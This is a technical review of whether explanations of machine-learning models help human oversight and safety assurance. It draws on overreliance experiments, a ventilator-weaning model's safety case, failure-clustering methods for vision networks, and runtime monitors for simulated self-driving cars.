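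Other medical studies are harder to use as evidence because of their design. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so there were no errors to catch. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that 50% trusted false diagnoses. That figure pools several explanation methods and doesn't show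 whether physicians would have trusted the same diagnoses less without an explanation.

Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that varied whether the AI's advice was correct. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. The review also links overreliance to time pressure and to explanations that users find very reassuring.

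If clinicians can't recognise wrong predictions, a system could try to withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. On the cases that the model got wrong, clinicians chose the correct treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Replacing the prediction with a message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. A runtime monitor, which has to decide during operation when not to trust an output, would miss some.

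### How explanations can make errors harder to catch

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In a test on fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI any better.

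Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their main study, crowd workers judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a written argument. About 100 people took part in each condition.

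On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the book reviews or logic questions. They tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they reduced accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions but increased it by 5% on the book reviews, perhaps because most of the AI's errors there were easy for people to spot. On both sets of reviews, explanations by human experts were no more effective than automatic ones.

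One objection is that these were post-hoc explanations of an opaque model, and that an interpretable model would have done better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested interpretable models in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it gave.

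Participants who saw a formula with two inputs were better at guessing what the model would predict. But the formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result. The finding rests mainly on one apartment, which the researchers had invented, but it is important because the formula was a perfectly faithful account of the model, which suggests that fidelity alone does not make people notice errors.

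Information overload seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. For a safety engineer, a simple warning about unusual inputs might therefore be more useful than a display of the model's workings. People also corrected the model more when they had made their own estimates first.

Language models can now write fluent explanations, but the results so far are not encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance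 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer to a visual puzzle before the explanation. When the AI was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation.

### Explanations that are easy to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). In five experiments, 731 people were asked to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. As an explanation, some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

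The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between effort and reward. People can solve a small maze themselves, so an explanation saves them little work. In a large maze, following a highlighted line is much easier than searching for the exit, so more people check the AI's answer.

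Three further results fit this account. Explanations that listed directions, such as "left, up, right", did not reduce overreliance compared with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

These mazes are close to an ideal case, however. The highlighted path proves the answer, and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI works. A saliency map on an X-ray does not show whether the patient has pneumonia. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in the path, whereas a real model can highlight the right part of an image and still misread it. A safety case that relies on explanations should establish whether an operator can use them to check the output with less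 work than doing the task alone.

Another way to get people to check an AI's advice is to make them wait for it or decide before seeing it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct advice, cancelling out the gain. In the gearbox example, these measures would raise both *c* and *r*, which could still be worthwhile where an accepted error is far more harmful than a wrongful rejection. Participants in the earlier study performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

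### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

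Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. The combination outperformed both when people alone were better than the AI, but adding a person reduced the AI's performance when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same design produced both outcomes. For classifying birds, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people 81% and the combination 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people were only 55% accurate and the combination 69%. People probably have trouble recognizing the AI's mistakes on tasks they do poorly themselves.

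This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on people to oversee a model that is more accurate than they are. Such arguments can still hold, because a less accurate person may catch kinds of errors that the model makes and people don't. But the developer then has to show that the person's errors are sufficiently independent of the model's.

The same three researchers published an update covering generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents found and analysed 420 papers. The overall pattern was much the same, but this time explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, since people who simply obeyed a better model would also improve. The researchers call the result exploratory and note that studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other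 ways.

### Pilots, controllers and others under time pressure

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator with a system that helped them choose where to divert. Eight pilots used each version of the system. In one scenario, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport, and the system recommended Hanover. Hanover was a plausible but poor choice, because many other flights would be diverting there too. The system ignored traffic, and the pilots knew that it considered only the factors on the screen.

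| Help from the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table of airport information only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations in an emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Colour hints throughout the flight, no recommendations | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

With such small groups, only the recommendations alone had a statistically significant effect, and the size of that effect is very uncertain. The experiment didn't test explanations separately, but the colours had a similar purpose because they marked each airport's weaknesses in red. Berlin was a good choice but had red marks for slightly wet runways. Pilots knew the wet runways hardly mattered, but many found the red hard to ignore. An accurate explanation can therefore mislead an operator by drawing attention to something unimportant.

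The effect on decision times varied. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with only the table. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, recommendations saved no time, because most pilots just checked the nearest airport, and those with a recommendation still had to verify it. Pilots who had also used the hints to plan ahead during normal flight decided 82 seconds sooner than those who had only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

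Most XAI methods do not answer the questions that the pilots asked. Only three of the 32 asked why the system had made a particular recommendation, while 17 wanted to know exactly what it took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Pilots could learn this in training, whereas they would have to take in a local explanation during the emergency, when they have little attention to spare. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that under time pressure, explanations can fix operators' attention on the model's interpretation of a problem and make errors harder to detect.

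Air traffic controllers did diagnose a model's mistakes in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). They commented aloud while watching AI agents manage a simulated sector, with displays of which aircraft each agent considered relevant. In one case, an agent treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that the speed difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that the agent was too cautious. Like the highlighted path through the maze, this display showed something people could check against their own knowledge. But the sessions had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors controllers missed, and the controllers weren't responsible for the traffic they watched.

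Participants in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) liked explanations that compared a ship's proposed manoeuvre with the alternatives, but they also reported a higher workload. The researchers warn that participants may have liked the explanations partly because they were new.

The evidence for cars and trains is thinner. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), 20 people judged explanations of driving scenes in an online questionnaire, which can't show whether a driver would take over in time. For railways, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) examines how people judge a system that fails to detect someone, which is closer to an assessor's work than a train driver's.

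### Lay participants, frequent errors and short sessions

Most of the large experiments used crowd workers, and it's hard to predict how the results would differ for professionals. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations led lay people to accept more wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. This suggests that crowd experiments may overstate how much explanations mislead experts. But experts may gain less from explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts did not benefit significantly. Professionals can also be misled, as the clinicians were by the biased model.

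Errors were also far more common than they would be in a system fit for safety-critical use. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the AI was wrong on 16% of the reviews and 35% of the logic questions. Errors also occurred on 20% of the mazes and, by design, on a large share of the clinical cases. People tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, so frequent errors probably kept participants alert. An operator who hasn't seen an error for months may be much less watchful, in which case these experiments overstate the share of errors operators would catch.

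Researchers have a practical reason to make errors frequent in these experiments, since rare errors require many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors people catch, a standard calculation gives about 385 wrong outputs per group. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, each group has to judge about 19,000 cases. At one error in 10,000, each group has to judge nearly four million. Measuring oversight directly is therefore difficult for the same reason as measuring very low failure rates by testing, which also requires a very large number of cases.

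The definition of an error can change a study's result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 participants judged medical images with AI help. The measured rate of overreliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers left out 23 ambiguous images. A safety case that quotes a catch rate should therefore state who decided which outputs were wrong and whether ambiguous cases were included.

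Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiments spent an average of 13 to 16 minutes on the task, and the pilots' sessions lasted about 90 minutes, whereas operators may work with a system for years. In that time they might learn where it fails, but they might also stop reading the explanations. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* gives some reason to doubt that experience will correct overreliance without help. Physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as more sensitive to a treatment. They then saw patients in both groups recover at the same rate, but most still believed the classification, even in a second experiment where the treatment didn't work at all.

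Some experiments come much closer to hospital work than an online survey does. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a data chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians in a similar simulation examined six patients with sepsis and received both safe and unsafe AI recommendations. But with only six patients, a single unsafe recommendation amounts to an error rate of 17%.

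## Case studies of explanations used as safety evidence

In a safety case, engineers use explanations alongside test results, design decisions and expert opinion. Case studies show whether they can combine these into an argument about a particular system. Case studies are much weaker evidence that such an argument would lead anyone to reject an unsafe system, because researchers usually build the argument for a single system that they expect to pass.

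### A model that advises on removing breathing tubes

Jia and colleagues worked through an unusually detailed example, the model that advises when to take hospital patients off ventilators. Doctors who remove the breathing tube from a patient's windpipe too early may have to put it back, sometimes urgently, but leaving it in too long causes needless discomfort and prolongs the risk of complications such as pneumonia. The model uses 25 inputs, including heart rate, ventilator settings and level of sedation, to predict whether the patient will be ready to have the tube removed in the next hour.

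The safety requirement is that the "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the breathing tube. This covers predictions that come too early or too late, but it doesn't specify how early or late is dangerous, or how often the model may be wrong. Without those numbers, an assessor can't use the requirement to decide whether a model passes.

Jia and colleagues compared six types of model on the same intensive care records. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who is ready above one who isn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

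| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

They chose the convolutional network, which detects local patterns in its input. It ranks about 8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 17% for logistic regression, the best of the interpretable models. Rudin would expect a much smaller advantage on data with meaningful inputs. But the random forest came last, even though random forests usually beat single decision trees, so the alternatives may have been tuned less carefully.

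The AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, so it is also not a failure rate. A hospital would use one cut-off, and that choice would determine how many patients had the tube removed too early and how many kept it too long.

### Tracing a bad prediction to the training data

Some patients in the records had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal. Their doctors may have removed it too early, and a model trained on these records could learn to make the same mistake. Jia and colleagues trained one network with the failed extubations and one without. Overall accuracy differed only slightly. They randomly picked one test patient on whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failures correctly advised keeping the tube in, while the other advised removing it.

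To investigate the difference, they used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one test patient would change if a particular training record counted slightly more. For a training record *z*, the influence is

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here *L* is the network's error on a record, and θ̂ are the trained weights. Each gradient ∇*L* shows how the error on that record would change if the weights changed slightly. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training error, and describes how steeply that error rises as the weights move away from θ̂. A positive result means that the training record is harmful, because giving it more weight in training would increase the error on the test patient.

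Suppose the network has a single weight, the gradient is 2 for the test patient and −3 for the training record, and *H* is 6. Counting the record more heavily in training increases the network's weight at a rate of 3/6 = 0.5. The error on the test patient rises by 2 for each unit increase in that weight, so the influence is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the record is harmful.

Three of the 15 most harmful records for the chosen patient were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore went ahead with the network trained without them.

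The decision is medically reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Three out of 15 is high only if failed extubations make up much less than a fifth of the training data. The formula describes a tiny change in the weight of one record, not the removal of a whole group. The choice of patient also mattered, because the network trained without the failures happened to be right about this one. A patient the other network was right about might have supported the opposite decision.

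A more direct test would be to run both networks on patients whose extubation failed and count how often each advised removing the tube. These patients suffered the harm that the requirement is meant to prevent, so they belong in the test data even if developers leave them out of the training data.

### Asking clinicians whether the ranking makes sense

Jia and colleagues next wanted to show that the network relied on medically relevant inputs. They used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares the activity of each unit in a network with its activity for a reference input. Their reference was an imaginary patient with the lowest value in the data for every input. They averaged each input's scores over all the patients to rank the inputs.

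Sedation level ranked as the most important input, followed by the proportion of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Jia and colleagues compared the ranking with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators, consulted clinicians, and concluded that the ranking fitted clinical expectations.

This check could expose a crude fault, such as a network that relied heavily on ethnicity, but it is less convincing evidence that the network is sound. No real patient has the lowest value for everything, and a different reference could produce a different ranking. An average over all patients can hide a small group for whom the network relies on something else. People also easily find reasons for a result they have already seen. The test would have been stronger if the clinicians had first written down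 the ranking they expected, or had tried to pick out the sound network from several faulty ones.

The ranking also can't rule out that the network only recognises when clinicians are already preparing to remove the tube. Clinicians control the ventilator's mode and the sedation, and may change both as they prepare. If the training labels record when clinicians removed tubes, the network could score well from these changes alone. Its ranking would look medically sensible, but its advice would come too late to be much use.

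### Counterfactuals for one patient

For robustness, Jia and colleagues used DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals for the same case. They applied it to a 78-year-old woman for whom the network's prediction strongly favored continued ventilation. A prediction above 0.5 means the tube should stay in.

| | The patient | Counterfactual 1 | Counterfactual 2 | Counterfactual 3 |
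|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest airway pressure set on the ventilator | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Trial of breathing unaided | No result | Completed | Completed | Completed |
| Ventilator mode | Original | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Number of other inputs changed | – | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prediction | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

The smallest number of changes was five, which Jia and colleagues take as a sign of robustness for this patient. They acknowledge that many more cases need testing to show that the model is robust.

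Even for this patient, five is only the smallest number of changes that DiCE found to flip the prediction. All three counterfactuals change the airway pressure, the breathing trial and the ventilator mode. The third makes two other changes, both slight: blood oxygen falls from 98% to 96%, and the volume of each breath rises from 541 to 560 millilitres. The three shared changes alone might flip the prediction, which anyone with access to the network could test by changing only those inputs and running it again.

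It's also unclear whether a prediction that takes more changes to flip is better. A completed breathing trial is good evidence that a patient can breathe without help, so it should affect the prediction. A network that didn't use this information would need more changes to flip its prediction and would get a better robustness score, but it would be a worse guide for doctors. A safety case needs evidence that the prediction stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as small measurement errors.

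### Where the evidence goes in the safety case

The top goal of the safety case is that the model meets the requirement for timely extubation. Jia and colleagues divide this goal into subgoals for each stage of development. The table shows where their evidence fits in the safety case and what else an assessor would need.

| Goal | Evidence | What an assessor would still need |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of model weighs performance against explainability | AUC comparison | The smallest gain that would justify an opaque model |
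| The choice of trained network respects the safety requirement | Influence scores for one patient | Both networks' errors on failed extubations |
| The model performs well | The same AUC comparison | Maximum rates of early and late advice |
| The model relies on valid clinical associations | DeepLIFT ranking, published criteria and clinicians' views | A description of a ranking that would fail |
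| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | A minimum standard, tested on many patients |

None of the five items has a pass threshold. The convolutional network has a higher AUC than five alternatives, but it may still be too dangerous to use. The safety case also leaves two goals undeveloped, on data quality and on whether the software is correctly built. Jia and colleagues write that their evidence is not enough to justify using the model on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary. Nobody had used the model in a hospital when they published.

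The case study shows that explanations can fit into a safety argument and makes that argument clear enough for others to criticise, but it doesn't show that the argument would reveal an unsafe model. Jia and colleagues could have tested this, because they had already trained a network that they considered less safe. They could have produced a DeepLIFT ranking and counterfactuals for that network too, and asked clinicians to review both sets without knowing which was which. If the clinicians had approved both, the later evidence in the safety case would not have helped anyone choose between the two networks.

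### A template for arguing that a model is interpretable

Safety cases that use explanations have to justify some of the same claims, so it makes sense to write those claims once as an assurance pattern. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template for arguing that a model is interpretable enough for its intended use. The developer has to show that the explanation method and format suit a particular audience, setting and time.

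The kind of explanation a project needs depends on why it needs one. In *Interpretability requirements*, Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons with one in which no accident is acceptable. The second project might prioritize explanations that help people predict what the model will do.

For the ventilator model, a developer might fill in the blanks twice.

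| Blank | Before approval | At the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Assessors, advised by clinicians | The clinician treating the patient |
| Time | During validation | Before the decision to remove the tube |
| Method | DeepLIFT, averaged over all patients | Counterfactuals for this patient |
| Format | A ranking of the 25 inputs | A short list of changes that would alter the advice |
| Question to answer | Does the model rely on sensible factors? | What would make this patient ready? |

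Filling in the template this way would stop a developer from presenting an explanation that worked for one audience as if it worked for all. It would also show which evidence is missing. For example, no clinician has used the counterfactuals at the bedside, so the second column would have no test results to support it.

The weak point is the claim that the method is suitable. Jia and colleagues support this claim with general reasons for both DeepLIFT and DiCE. DeepLIFT handles abrupt changes in a network's gradient, and DiCE is one of the few methods designed to produce counterfactuals with all the qualities Jia and colleagues want. These are good reasons to try the methods, but they don't show that either one explains this network faithfully. Even if a template requires developers to provide evidence of faithfulness, someone has to run tests to produce it.

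### Rules inside the controller

Kurd and Kelly's gas turbine controller avoids the problem of fidelity because its rules are part of the network rather than a later description of it. Kurd and Kelly derived limits on the rules from an analysis of the turbine's hazards, and training could adjust the controller only within those limits.

A rule of this kind might reduce the fuel flow when the turbine is hot and its speed is rising. An engineer can read the rule, work out the largest fuel flow it permits, and check whether that could overheat the blades. This gives the assessor a pass-or-fail limit, which the ventilator study lacks. The limit still applies after further training, whereas a DeepLIFT ranking describes only the version of the network it was computed from.

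The method suits a controller with a few physical inputs. Experts can write rules about temperature and speed, but they can't write comparable rules about the pixels of a camera image. The argument also depends on the hazard analysis being right. An assessor has to check what happens when several rules apply at once, since rules that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

### Grouping a vision system's mistakes by cause

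One of the most practical uses of explanations for image-processing networks is to sort known mistakes. A network may get thousands of test images wrong, and engineers can't study a saliency map for each one. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with IEE, a car sensor company whose products include systems that detect whether a driver is drowsy or looking away from the road.

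HUDD works as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. For each of these, calculate how much every unit inside the network contributed to the output. The result is a heatmap for each layer.
3. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps and group the images whose heatmaps are similar.
4. Show an engineer a few images from each group, so that the engineer can work out what they have in common.
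5. Select new, unlabelled images that resemble the groups, have people label them, and retrain the network.

In one group of eye images, the eyes were looking straight ahead, but the network's eight possible answers, such as "top left" and "bottom right", didn't include the middle. The engineers had to add a ninth answer, because more training images with the same eight labels wouldn't have fixed the problem.

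The groups also fit well into ordinary safety analysis, because engineers can estimate how often each situation occurs, how much harm the mistake could do and what might prevent it. In a system that detects children left in cars, a bag in a child seat may be common but causes only a false alarm. A mistake about the direction of a driver's gaze is far more serious, because it could prevent a warning when the driver isn't watching the road.

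Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. The table is based on the assumption that an engineer looks at five images from each group. The last column shows the better result from two simpler methods, which drew the same number of new images at random.

| Task | Wrong images | Groups | Share to inspect | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |
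| Drowsiness | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.1% | 68.1% | 66.7% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 45.0% | 75.2% | 73.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.7% | 93.0% | 92.7% |

Accuracy rose by as much as 30 percentage points, but most of the gain came from more training images. HUDD beat the simpler methods by 0.3 to 2.1 points. That difference could still matter for a safety-critical system, but average accuracy doesn't show whether the most dangerous mistakes became rarer.

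Fahmy and colleagues also checked whether the groups had plausible causes. Some images came from a simulator, so the researchers knew the exact head angle, eye opening and so on. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned fully to one side, and counted a group as explained if its images clustered around one of these values. By this measure, HUDD found a likely cause for 87% of the groups for gaze, 88% for head position and 57% for drowsiness. Many of the remaining groups seemed to have a cause that the simulator didn't record, such as visible teeth. The study didn't test whether engineers would identify the causes correctly.

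The same team later ran a stricter test and found that the heatmaps might not be necessary. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, deliberately caused failures, for example with poor lighting or a badly adjusted camera, so that they knew the correct grouping in advance. They compared 99 ways of forming groups. The best one described each image with a separate network trained on ordinary photographs and grouped the images that looked alike, without using heatmaps or looking inside the faulty network.

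With the best methods, an average of 94.3% of the images in a group had the same cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. These methods remained reliable when a cause accounted for less than 10% of the failures. The result is more credible because it was unfavourable to the team's own earlier method. However, poor lighting and a badly adjusted camera are visible in the image, which favours grouping by appearance. Heatmaps might still do better if a network made the same internal mistake on images that looked different.

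Both methods start with mistakes that testers have already found. If no test image shows a pedestrian with an umbrella, neither method will reveal that the network fails to detect such pedestrians. The methods are therefore better evidence that engineers understand the known failures than that few unknown failures remain.

### Saliency maps as a runtime monitor

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested whether saliency maps could warn that a simulated car was about to leave the road. A neural network steered the car directly from camera images. In normal driving, the maps highlighted the edges of the lane. Shortly before the car left the road, the highlighting was often more scattered and included parts of the background.

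ThirdEye reduces each map to a single number. One version uses the map's average brightness, another uses the change from the previous map, and a third uses a separate network's error in reconstructing the map after compressing it. The monitor records these numbers during normal driving and sets an alarm threshold that only 5% of them should exceed. It then raises an alarm whenever the highest number in a window of about a second exceeds the threshold.

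The researchers collected 349 failures in which the car left the road. Some happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, which the network had never seen in training. Two-thirds came from networks in which a program had introduced faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye, which measured the change between maps, raised an alarm before 99% of the failures. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that looks only for unfamiliar camera images, caught 86%. The alarms came one to three seconds in advance, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

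ThirdEye's false alarms are a serious problem. Only 44% of its alarms came before a real failure, even though the test contained many failures. In normal driving, a 5% false-alarm rate with one check a second would mean 180 false alarms an hour. If the car would otherwise leave the road once in 1,000 hours, the monitor would raise 180,000 false alarms for every real failure. Drivers would soon ignore it, and a car that braked at every alarm would itself be dangerous.

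The results for the faulty networks also need careful interpretation, because Stocco and colleagues set the threshold using a sound network and then used it to monitor the faulty ones. A manufacturer that had unknowingly built a faulty network would have no sound one, so it would set the threshold using the faulty network's own maps, which the monitor might then classify as normal. This problem doesn't affect the results for failures in bad weather. ThirdEye detected between 96% and 100% of those, but only about a third of its alarms were correct.

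*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) repeated the comparison, with two members of the original team among its authors. The study adjusted the time windows to the actual frame rates, which left 265 failures, and added monitors based on a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about how to steer, the situation is probably unfamiliar.

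| Test | Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ThirdEye | 99% | 44% |
| 2022 | SelfOracle | 86% | 31% |
| 2024 | ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| 2024 | SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |
| 2024 | Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| 2024 | Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

The ensembles caught more failures than ThirdEye with far fewer false alarms. ThirdEye also took about 105 times as long as an ensemble to process each image. Its method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from 20 noisy copies of the image. *MarMot* (2023) similarly warns that such monitors may be impractical without a lot of dedicated computing power.

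The 2024 figures may overstate how well all the monitors perform, since Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold that gave its best results on these same failures. They also had to retrain the steering network for the ensembles, so the comparison isn't entirely like for like. But the difference in false alarms is too large to dismiss, and the researchers had no obvious reason to favour the ensembles over a tool that two of them had helped to create. An independent team still needs to repeat the test, preferably with another simulator and a more modern driving system.

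Saliency maps have another disadvantage in cars that use several components to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a route and control the wheels. Each map describes a single network, but a crash may result from small errors in several components. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) therefore built a monitor that uses signals from all of these components to predict whether the car will crash within three seconds. With a target of false alarms on 5% of safe frames, it caught more of the dangerous moments than the best alternative, by 15 percentage points in simulated highway driving and 24 in simulated city driving. Each prediction takes only about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

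EvoEye doesn't explain its warnings, and its 5% target has the same practical problem as ThirdEye's. EvoEye improves by searching the simulator for situations it gets wrong and retraining on them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses before deployment, but each retrained version is a new monitor that needs its own evidence. Cheng and colleagues also point out that three seconds may not be enough time to prevent a crash.

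HUDD and ThirdEye were each applied to a safety task for which explanations seemed useful, but in later comparisons, methods without explanations did the tasks better. The explanations may still have value, but a developer who wants to use them in a safety case should first compare them with a simpler method.

### Projects for trains, cars and spacecraft

Two European projects have tried to combine explanations, monitors and safety arguments into systems that industry could use. One of them, the EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN, is coordinated by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and has case studies in cars, railways and space. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes SAFEXPLAIN's approach as "explainability by design", which means choosing explanation methods at each stage of development instead of adding them to a finished model.

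insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a small demonstration that the project presented in July 2025. It consists of replaceable parts, some of which make predictions while others supervise them or diagnose faults. In the space example, AI identifies a satellite and estimates its position and orientation so that another spacecraft can dock with it. The platform watches for faulty sensors and for data that have drifted away from what the model was trained on. The car version is meant to support assisted braking, and the railway version to detect anomalies in signalling or on-board equipment.

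The AI in this design influences decisions but doesn't make them alone, so other components can limit the effect of a wrong prediction. This safeguard may well contribute more to safety than the explanations do. insideHPC repeats the project's description of the result as "safe by construction", but gives no detection or false-alarm rates that would let readers check the claim. To find out what the explanations add to safety, the developers would have to run the same docking tests with and without them.

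SAFEXPLAIN's plan for assessment is better than most. According to CORDIS's *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, the EU's summary of the project, certification experts from one partner review the designs, and outside experts then carry out an independent assessment. The value of the independent assessment depends on what the outside experts receive. Experts who receive only documents can find gaps in an argument, but they can't measure how often a monitor misses a failure.

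The German project safe.trAIn studied driverless regional trains, whose AI must detect obstacles on open track. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes how researchers built the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. They listed known weaknesses of AI, looked for a way to measure each one, and included the measurements in the argument. This is more orderly than starting with a popular explanation method and looking for a goal it might support.

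Explanations play a fairly small part in safe.trAIn. ScrutinAI helps engineers look for patterns in a model's failures, much as HUDD does. Another tool, PROWL, compares camera images with stored examples and flags objects that fall outside the conditions the system was designed for. A related part of the project defined those conditions for railways, including weather and track equipment, in a published German specification. Such a definition is needed to judge whether PROWL was right to flag an object.

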